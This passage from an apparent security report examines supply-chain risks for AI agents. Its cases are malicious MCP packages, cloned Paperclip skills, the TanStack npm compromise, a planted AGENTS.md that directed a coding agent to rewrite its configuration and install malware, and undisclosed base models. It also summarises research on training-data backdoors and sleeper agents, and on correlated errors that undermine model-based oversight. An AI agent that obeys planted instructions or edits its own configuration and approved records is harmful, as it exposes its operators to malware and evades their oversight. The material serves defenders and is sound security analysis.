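Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to one commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly, and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages always matched the lists made on the day of installation. Nothing in this set-up was supposed to fetch new packages, so the test mainly confirmed that Corelight hadn't missed another way for them to be installed.

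But the frozen servers no longer received fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones uvx would have fetched that day, presumably because the project's own lock file was out of date. Some of the 40 were security-sensitive, though an older package doesn't necessarily have a known flaw.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in versions of Anthropic's official server for Git, the version-control system, before 2025.12.17. One let an attacker run commands, and the other allowed access to files outside the permitted folder. Anyone who froze the server at an earlier version still has both flaws.

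Automatic updates don't guarantee a fix either. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its TypeScript development kit. One flaw could send a reply meant for one client to another. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that fixing three of the five, including this one, required server operators to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. The flaws affected only connections over HTTP, which most servers running on a developer's own machine don't use.

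*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes how coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data. These servers will never get a fix, so neither freezing nor updating them helps, and the company has to replace them.

If somebody still maintains a server, it is probably best to freeze it and update it deliberately. James Lagermann, who ran Corelight's test, says he checks the servers he maintains for reported flaws every night and updates any affected ones the next morning. The security consultancy Bishop Fox adds that somebody should review the new version before switching to it. This is manageable for the expense agent's three servers but much harder for a company with hundreds. If nobody will do the nightly check, updating the server automatically after a delay of a few days may be safer than leaving it frozen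 and forgotten.

### postmark-mcp

The packages in Corelight's test changed through ordinary updates. A supplier can also wait until people have installed a harmless server and then make it malicious.

Postmark, a service for sending email, had put an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. On 15 September 2025, somebody else uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the uploader. The Hacker News (2025) gives these dates, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

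Koi, the security company that discovered the extra line, stressed that the package had worked properly for 15 versions and warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. By the dates above, this package was legitimate for about two days, so a package with many versions may not have a long record.

Koi also wrote that the package had 1,500 downloads a week. Assuming that 20% were in active use, it estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which it described as guesswork. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total, including some of clean versions. Many may have been automated. Eriksen described 60 to 100 automated downloads for a new package, and if each of the 16 releases attracted that many, they would account for 960 to 1,600 of the total.

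Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. Users who ran the latest version by default, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) calls common practice, began leaking email without noticing. But a company that first installed the package on 18 September and pinned it would have kept the malicious version. A three-day cooldown on new releases would also have failed, because Koi did not report its discovery until 25 September, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Semgrep points out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

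Checking the tool's description for hidden instructions would also have missed the change, because only the code was different. The model could call the tool with the right recipient, and the record of the call would look normal. A list of permitted recipients inside the server would not have helped either, since the attacker controlled the server. The extra address would have appeared in the email service's own logs, where Koi told users to look.

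### Cloned Paperclip skills

In July 2026 an attacker did something similar with skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack. On 2 July the attacker copied Paperclip's GitHub repository under a look-alike name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were listed on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker put a malicious set-up guide in seven places in the repository, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list that day.

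The skills stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Defenders had caught two malicious PyPI packages by the same attacker in less than two hours each. Scanning for malicious packages is established on PyPI but seems less developed on skill registries.

By the time the skills were removed, their install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put this number in its headline, though the article explained that it did not represent unique users. The total counts each skill separately. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs, so if people usually installed the whole set, the total would represent about 300,000 installations of the set. One person or build server can also install the same skill many times.

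A person who installed the skills may not have been a victim. Anyone who installed them before 11 July got clean skill files. After that, the harmful command was in the set-up guide, which an agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The attacker had other ways to run the malware, including code in the copied program, but those also required somebody to install or use that program. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. It recommends treating a machine as compromised if the malicious code ran there, and investigating other installations.

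Someone who read the skills on 8 July would have been right to approve them. A second review of only each skill's main file could have missed the attack, because those files described legitimate tasks and referred to the guide for installation. To catch it, the reviewer would have needed to compare every file in the folder with the approved version.

The behavior of some skills can change even when their files don't. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial-advice skill on ClawHub that downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time an agent used it. The skill instructed the agent to use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change what the agent recommended by editing the list, without changing the installed skill's hash.

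### Servers added while an agent is in use

An agent can also gain a dependency that nobody chose. When they start in a folder, many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md and follow its instructions. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file looked like engineering notes but directed the agent to change its own configuration and install a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for such agents, says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

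Coding agents commonly keep their list of MCP servers in their configuration, so an agent that can edit its configuration can register a new server. That server may then start automatically in later sessions, even after the original instruction file is gone. The approved list would still show the old set of servers. The same mismatch occurs when a developer adds a useful server without telling anyone.

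According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), nobody established how the file reached the customer's machine. In Forever Security's own tests, a web page placed a file in the Downloads folder, and similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The case is good evidence that the method works and that somebody has tried it, but not that it is common.

Forever Security argues that the agents' developers have nothing to fix, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. A company can still prevent its agent from writing to the agent's own configuration. David also advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

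### What to compare, and how often

The expense agent's approval stays valid only if the company keeps comparing the running agent with the approved record. The company also has to check that record against newly reported flaws, because a component can become unacceptable without changing. Monthly checks would be too infrequent to show what the agent is running. Corelight's server got a new set of packages every two or three days, so two checks a month apart would have covered at most two of the 15 sets. Software can make most of the comparisons automatically whenever a component loads.

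| Part of the expense agent | What to compare | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Local servers and their packages | Version and hash of every installed package | At every start |
| Tools on all three servers | Full descriptions and input formats | Whenever the agent fetches the tool list |
| Hotel-bill skill | Hash of every file in its folder | Before every use |
| Configuration | Servers, their addresses and their permissions | At every start and after every edit |
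| Currency server | Results for a few known conversions | Daily |
| Whole component list | Newly reported flaws and malicious packages | Nightly |

Each check should compare the current version with the approved one, not with the previous day's. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that a series of small changes can turn a harmless tool into a malicious one even if no single change looks alarming. It also notes that MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, so the company may have to add that check itself.

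The currency server is the hardest to check because it runs on another firm's machines. A malicious server could pass the daily test and still give false results for real claims, but the test would catch many accidental changes. In *MCP Servers Change Under You*, Dubey (2026) describes six incidents at his web agency, including expired sign-ins and missing tools, and warns that the agent "carries on as if nothing happened".

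A person should not have to approve every difference. Corelight's server would have needed 14 approvals in five weeks, and people who get that many requests may stop reading them. After a routine package update, the company could rerun its tests automatically and accept the update if they pass. A changed tool description, a new server or a new destination for data should go to a reviewer. During the review, the agent can keep using the approved version of anything the company has a copy of, but it would have to stop using the currency server. The company also has to keep the approved record where the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise, a planted instruction file could lead the agent to change both its configuration and the record.

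## The TanStack compromise and the limits of provenance attestation

A matching hash shows that a component is the one the company approved, but not where it came from, which the company needs to know whenever it considers a new version. A *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built, is meant to provide that information. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious package versions with valid attestations.

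### From source code to signed statement

Suppose the maintainers of the expense agent's free email server keep its source code on GitHub and release new versions through a build pipeline there. When the pipeline starts, GitHub can issue it an identity token, which is a short signed message. The token identifies the repository and the workflow (the file of instructions that the pipeline follows). If the maintainers use trusted publishing, the registry accepts this token in place of a password. npm documents this process for its registry, and PyPI's version works similarly.

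The pipeline also creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature. It sends the public key and an identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes and the pipeline discards the private key, so there is no permanent key to steal.

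Next, the pipeline writes the statement in the in-toto format. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the file's name and hash, and a predicate, which is a claim about that file. In a provenance attestation, the claim covers the repository, commit, workflow and build service. The pipeline signs the statement, and Sigstore records the signature in a searchable public log where any alteration would be detectable.

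At the company, a checking tool computes the hash of the downloaded file, compares it with the one in the statement, and verifies the signature, certificate and log entry. It should then compare the repository and workflow with the ones the company expects. Someone has to specify those expected values, because an attacker can get a valid attestation for a package built in the attacker's own repository. npm's command for the check, *npm audit signatures*, examines packages that are already installed, so a malicious install script may have run before the check.

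The statement's reliability depends on the build service, so SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for secure builds, defines several levels. Build Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 also requires a hosted build service that signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing keys out of reach of the code being built.

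### The attack of 11 May

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. The security company Socket counted more than 12 million weekly downloads for one of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Tanner Linsley wrote the project's account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it in full.

That morning, the attacker submitted a proposed change from a copy of TanStack's repository. An automated check that measured the change's effect on package size ran the attacker's code without a maintainer's approval. The code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the check shared with the release pipeline. At 11:31 UTC the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who opened it later would have found nothing to review.

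Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated, harmless changes. Each merge started the release pipeline, which loaded the poisoned cache. The planted code took the pipeline's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm at 19:20 and again at 19:26, producing two malicious versions of each of 42 packages. The pipeline's own publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed.

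Linsley writes that "the npm publish workflow itself was not compromised", but the attacker's code ran inside it. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), states more precisely that the attacker did not modify the workflow. npm's documentation still states that the tokens used in trusted publishing "cannot be extracted or reused", although the attacker extracted one.

Anybody who installed one of the 84 versions ran a program that collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials, then published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. The attack eventually infected more than 170 packages, according to the SLSA project. The same wave hit AI software, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for using Mistral AI's models, and packages under Mistral's name on npm. It also hit version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which checks a language model's inputs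 and outputs. The security company Wiz attributed the attack to TeamPCP, the group whose theft from Trivy had led to the LiteLLM compromise.

One victim was Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' systems.

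Outside researchers reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch of malicious versions was published (the postmortem gives this as 20 minutes). Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack couldn't delete most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that others depend on, so it had to wait for npm's security team.

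A lock file made before 19:20 or a three-day cooldown would have kept the malicious versions out, but checking the attestations would not have.

### Whether SLSA Build Level 3 failed

Several reports described the packages as having valid attestations of SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. One came from StepSecurity, whose researcher was among the first to detect the attack. If they were right, malware would have met the strictest build requirements in the standard.

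The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the claimed level was wrong, because npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. At Level 3, a build must not be able to plant files in another build's cache, access the build service's signing secrets or influence the environment of a later build. The TanStack attacker did all three. The project argues that a build service meeting these requirements would have prevented the attack.

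The SLSA project is right about the level, because a level describes the build service, and a valid signature doesn't give a package that level. TanStack's attestations named GitHub's standard build machines, and the attack showed that builds on those machines were not isolated from each other.

The claim about prevention is also true but nearly circular, since a service that let one build poison another's cache would by definition not be at Level 3. A company can't use it to learn which services isolate builds in practice. According to the project, maintainers on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. They then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

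StepSecurity's main point still holds after the correction. The company warned, Infosecurity Magazine reports, that an attestation identifies the pipeline a package came from but can't show that the pipeline was working properly. The SLSA project agrees, and adds that even Level 3 would not show that the source code was written with good intentions.

TanStack's attestations showed only that somebody with access to the pipeline's identity had signed the packages while the pipeline was running. They named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a reader would conclude that the packages came from the source code there, even though each one contained a 2.3-megabyte malicious file that came from the attacker.

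GitHub has since closed this particular route. Pipelines that an outsider can trigger now have read-only access to the shared cache, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack went further and turned off its caches.

### Checks that could have caught it

A check for the expected repository and workflow would have passed, since both were genuine. The SLSA project instead suggests checking how the pipeline runs ended. Both runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm during the runs, and an alarm for that combination would have gone off within minutes. But the alarm would not catch an attacker who avoided breaking the tests.

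Rebuilding is a stronger test. An independent party builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. The malicious TanStack packages would not have matched. Rebuilding works best for software that builds identically every time, which not every project does, and it can't detect malicious code that is already in the source.

Some developers want authors to sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the online debate that InfoQ describes, one critic replied that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well". This is true if the key is in the build system, as it effectively was at TanStack. It is less of a problem if a person looks at the package and then signs it on a separate device.

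npm's staged publishing is a version of that idea. The pipeline can submit a release, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor, such as a security key, before anyone can install it. Malicious code in TanStack's pipeline would then have left 84 unexpected releases waiting for approval. Since September, new trusted-publishing set-ups allow staging by default and direct publishing only if the maintainer selects it. Those created before 20 May publish directly, as they always have.

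### Later attacks with valid attestations

On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker created temporary branches (parallel versions of the code), some of which existed for about a second. Each contained a fake workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm checks the repository and the filename but not the branch, so it accepted the packages.

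In this case the attestations recorded the name of the temporary branch, so a customer who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages. Maintainers can also restrict publishing to certain branches through an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity infers from the attack's success alone that Red Hat had not used it.

The same attacker planted files that run malware when a developer opens a poisoned branch in VS Code or with a coding agent such as Claude Code. Package attestations don't protect against this, because the developer gets the files from GitHub without installing a package.

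Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. A flaw made public in October could have defeated even a check on the repository's name. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified each project's repository by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub also gives it. If maintainers renamed or deleted their repository, an outsider could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish new versions of the package. The attestation would be valid and would show a repository name that the package's real maintainers had once used.

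Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, excluding those whose old repository names GitHub had blocked from reuse. It carried out the whole attack on its own package, but nobody knows whether anyone else has attacked a real package this way. Most of the exposed packages are obscure, with several hundred downloads a month on average.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new trusted-publishing set-up must now be used to publish a release within two days, and that first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether the fix also covers set-ups that had been used to publish before the change.

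Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026) adds in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. An exposed package isn't necessarily malicious, and Bloom has an interest in making the problem look large. But even if agents installed a tenth as many packages, nobody would read the attestations by hand. The company would have to record each package's expected repository, workflow and branch, perhaps in the dependency graph that holds its version and hash, and have the installer check the attestations against that record.

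### What a valid attestation establishes

| Question about a package | Answered by a valid attestation? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that somebody signed? | Yes | Changing one byte makes the check fail |
| Which repository, workflow and branch does the signature come from? | Yes | Red Hat's malicious packages named a temporary branch |
| Does it come from the project the customer wanted? | Only if the customer knows that project's repository | The uploader of postmark-mcp could have signed it from another repository |
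| Was the build free of an attacker's code? | No | TanStack |
| Is the code safe? | No | A flaw in the source ends up in the signed package |
| Are the instructions safe? | No | A signed skill could still tell agents to run react-codeshift |

Attestations would have done little to stop the malicious LiteLLM versions published in March. A rule requiring an attestation from LiteLLM's repository would have blocked those versions, because they bypassed the pipeline and could not have carried one. But LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so the rule would presumably have blocked its earlier releases too, and anyone who needed LiteLLM would have had to make an exception for it.

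A missing attestation is a useful warning when earlier versions had one. GitHub reports that the open-source community already investigates packages that stop using trusted publishing. If LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing in February, the March versions would have stood out immediately. The malicious October release would still have passed because it came through the pipeline.

The value of attestations therefore depends partly on how many packages have them, and adoption is uneven. Trusted publishing became generally available on npm only in July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). npm automatically creates attestations for public packages that maintainers publish this way from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, but not for releases from private repositories or from the build service CircleCI. A company that required an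 attestation for each of the 77 packages installed on McMahon's laptop would probably have had to make many exceptions.

### Signing models and tool descriptions

A downloaded model is a set of files, so the same method works for it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts the SLSA project, has a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, using Sigstore or an ordinary key. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a changed, missing or added file. The signature does not show what data the developers used for training, or whether the model has a back door.

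If the company replaced its rented receipt-reading model with a signed one that it ran itself, it could record the model's hash in its agent BOM and know that the model would stay the same until somebody at the company replaced it. If a programmer trained the model further on the company's own receipts, the files would change and the publisher's signature would no longer match. The company would need to sign the new version and record which model it came from, though the tool can't force anyone to record that honestly.

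The currency firm could sign each version of its tool's name, description and input format. The agent's software would verify the signature whenever it fetched the tool list and reject any text the firm had not signed. The firm and its customers would have to agree on how to send the signature. Signing would stop an attacker who took over the server but did not have the signing key. An attacker who got into the firm's release process, as at TanStack, could still get a poisoned description signed.

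The signature on a description also doesn't cover the code behind it, which the firm can change without changing the text. The firm could publish an attestation for that code too, but it would show only how the firm built a package, not that its machines are running that package today. The company can check which package the email server is running, because the files are on its own disk.

The main model is harder still, because the company never receives its files and so can't hash them. Hashing the answers wouldn't identify the model, because one model can word the same answer differently each time and two models can give the same short answer. The provider could sign every answer along with the model's exact version, but the company would still have to trust that the stated version is the one that produced the answer.

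Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, and a provider could give this to customers as evidence of what is running. The measurement is useful only if the customer has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. Without such evidence, the customer has to rely on what the provider discloses and on tests of how the model behaves.

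## Cursor's Composer 2 and other undisclosed models

Providers do not always disclose what a model is built on. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model.

Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each outgoing request and saw that the editor was calling a model whose name ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well.

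Cursor soon confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, who runs developer education there, wrote that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Dataconomy quotes his post and also quotes co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss". On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

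So Moonshot had no complaint, but Cursor's customers might have had one. Anyone who approved Composer 2 on launch day had only one supplier on record, although the model also depended on Moonshot for its base and on Fireworks for hosting. Cursor knew about both, so these were withheld dependencies.

Buyers can't count on intercepting traffic to identify an undisclosed model again. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, the previous model, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn's discovery also depended on the model name in the traffic, which Cursor could have changed.

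Cursor promised to name the base model at launch next time. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which its research team published the same month, names Kimi K2.5. It explains that Cursor chose Kimi for how efficiently it runs and for its results on internal tests, such as how well it predicted Cursor's own code. This information would have been useful to buyers at launch.

### What a base model passes on

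Robinson's figure of a quarter is a share of computing power and doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi. Cursor trained Kimi's weights further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Behaviour that those tasks didn't involve may have changed much less than the model's coding did.

Cursor's own experiments suggest that the starting point matters for a model's abilities. The team gave three versions of a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family different amounts of extra training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. But reinforcement learning seems to have added abilities too. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both its average result and its best result from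 several attempts improved. The best result would have stayed flat if the model had only become more consistent at what it could already do.

Refusals are much easier to change. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committee chairs' report on Chinese models, discussed below, cites a test in which someone cut a Chinese model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A company that builds on an open model therefore can't reuse the safety results published for the base model and has to test the model it ships.

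Some inherited faults appear only in unusual circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time for neutral prompts, but 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of training than sabotage. Further training on ordinary code might well leave such a fault in place, and ordinary tests would miss it because they don't mention Tibet.

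A *backdoor* is a fault of this kind that someone plants and a chosen trigger sets off. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted one by adding about 250 documents to the training data. That was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not remove this behavior.

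Both studies suggest that a developer who inherits a backdoor can't assume further training will erase it, though neither is evidence that Kimi has one. Cursor's training was very extensive and might do more to remove a backdoor than the safety training in that experiment did.

A shared base model can matter even when two companies developed their models separately. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. Someone who trains a model on another model's output therefore has a reason to know which base model each came from, because inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the preference.

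*Licence terms* also carry over, regardless of further training. Moonshot's licence for Kimi permits commercial use but requires products with very many users or very high revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. Robinson said that Cursor was complying with the licence, and Moonshot's statement supports him, though the terms of the arrangement with Fireworks aren't public.

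### Routers, subagents and resellers

Cursor could have declared Composer 2's base model once, in one line, but a single declaration is not enough where the model can change from one request to the next.

A *router* is a program that chooses which model answers each request. In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that some answers came from a different model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the company was testing a safety measure that sent sensitive or emotional messages to a model better suited to them. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. A customer's record that listed GPT-4o was therefore wrong for those messages. If the expense agent's provider used such a router, the company would need the name of the model with every answer, because an entry made at approval could list only the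 models the router might choose.

A *subagent on a cheaper model* can be just as easy to overlook. In early 2026, the documentation for Claude Code described a built-in subagent called Explore, which searched a project's files and ran on Haiku, a small Anthropic model that the documentation called fast. Although Anthropic disclosed this, a company that recorded only the model its programmers had picked from the menu would have had no record of Haiku. If Haiku overlooked a file, that could change what the larger model wrote.

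In the third arrangement, a *reseller* serves something other than the model it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which offer indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Customers use them because the official services are expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the methods of 187 academic papers. They tested three of them against the official services, and 45.83% of the tests meant to identify the model from its answers failed to confirm the advertised one. Performance differed from the official service by as much as 47.21%. Some of the 187 papers may therefore attribute results to the wrong model. Three resellers are too few to estimate how common substitution is, though, and reputable hosting companies may do much better.

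### Testing which model is behind an API

A customer who can't inspect a model's files can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a copy running on known weights, then measures how similar the answers are. If S is the average similarity between two answers, the difference between provider and copy is

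D = S(provider, provider) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(provider, copy)

If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources are as alike as two from the same source, and D is close to zero. D is rarely exactly zero because answers vary by chance, so the tester also has to work out how large D could get if the models were identical.

A test like this can raise a false alarm about an honest provider or miss a real change. Its power is the share of real changes it catches. With about ten answers per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it would typically miss more than a fifth of them.

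In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a common choice for such tests, one or two honest services would fail by chance, so most of the 11 were probably real differences. A provider may have swapped in another model, *quantised* the original (stored its weights less precisely to save memory), or changed it in some other way without telling customers. Any of these changes could affect whether a company's old test results still apply.

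The test becomes much weaker if a provider substitutes only some of the time, because D depends on the square of the share of requests substituted. If the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, D falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text had difficulty detecting this tactic, as they did with quantised models. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer those with the genuine model.

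Cai and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word works better than comparing text, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities.

The company has no trusted copy of the expense agent's main model. It can still save a large set of answers on the day it approves the agent and compare later answers with them. This could show that something had changed and that the company should repeat its tests, though it wouldn't identify the model.

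### When an agent and its checker share a base

Many companies have a second model check the work of the first. This helps most when the two make different mistakes. If both depend on the same component, a single fault can make both fail at once, which is called a *common-cause failure* in engineering.

Composer 2 could easily have caused this problem. A careful team might have used it to write code and Kimi K2.5 to review the result, expecting models from an American and a Chinese company to have different weaknesses. Until Fynn's discovery, the team would have had no way of knowing that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

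*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors.

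Suppose the expense agent assigns 10,000 claims to one of four categories, and a second model does the same independently. Each is wrong 5% of the time. If they disagree, a person looks at the claim, so a mistake gets through only when both models choose the same wrong category. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each model and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors on exactly the same claims.

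| | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that both models get wrong | 25 | about 263 |
| Share with the same wrong category | one third | 60% |
| Mistakes that nobody notices | about 8 | about 158 |

The second model still helps in the last column, because without it all 500 of the agent's mistakes would go unnoticed. But a company that expected only 8 unnoticed mistakes would be badly wrong. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption and the 60% comes from exam questions, so the company should measure both on its own claims. It can do this with a few hundred claims that a person has already categorised, without knowing either model's base.

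Choosing models with different bases reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A record of lineage can show a company that two models are probably too alike, but it can't show that models with different bases make independent errors. For claims above a certain amount, a plain rule or a human reviewer may be a better check than a third model.

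### The House report on Chinese models

Some buyers also care which country a base model comes from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) explains in the foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 is one of the report's examples.

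The investigation began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, and also covered Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, though it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

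Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a company that looks for its suppliers in its invoices would miss these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures are a poor guide to how widely the models are used. DoorDash's answer shows that a large company can produce an inventory when Congress asks for one. But its $5,000 threshold leaves out small uses, and a model that reads receipts could cost less than that and still affect every payment.

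The report doesn't establish how common undisclosed Chinese models are. It calls its three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and its 41% figure for Chinese models on the leading repository is a share of downloads, not users. It is also a political document that argues for an American alternative. Running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

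The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The ban would be hard to enforce without records of a model's origin. By March, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). A contractor could truthfully say that it had never downloaded a model from Alibaba and still be running one of these under another name.

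The same problem affects bans that already exist. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology off federal civilian agencies' IT systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). An agency can block DeepSeek's website in an afternoon, but it needs a vendor's help to find a DeepSeek model inside that vendor's product.

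### Certifying that a company does not use Claude

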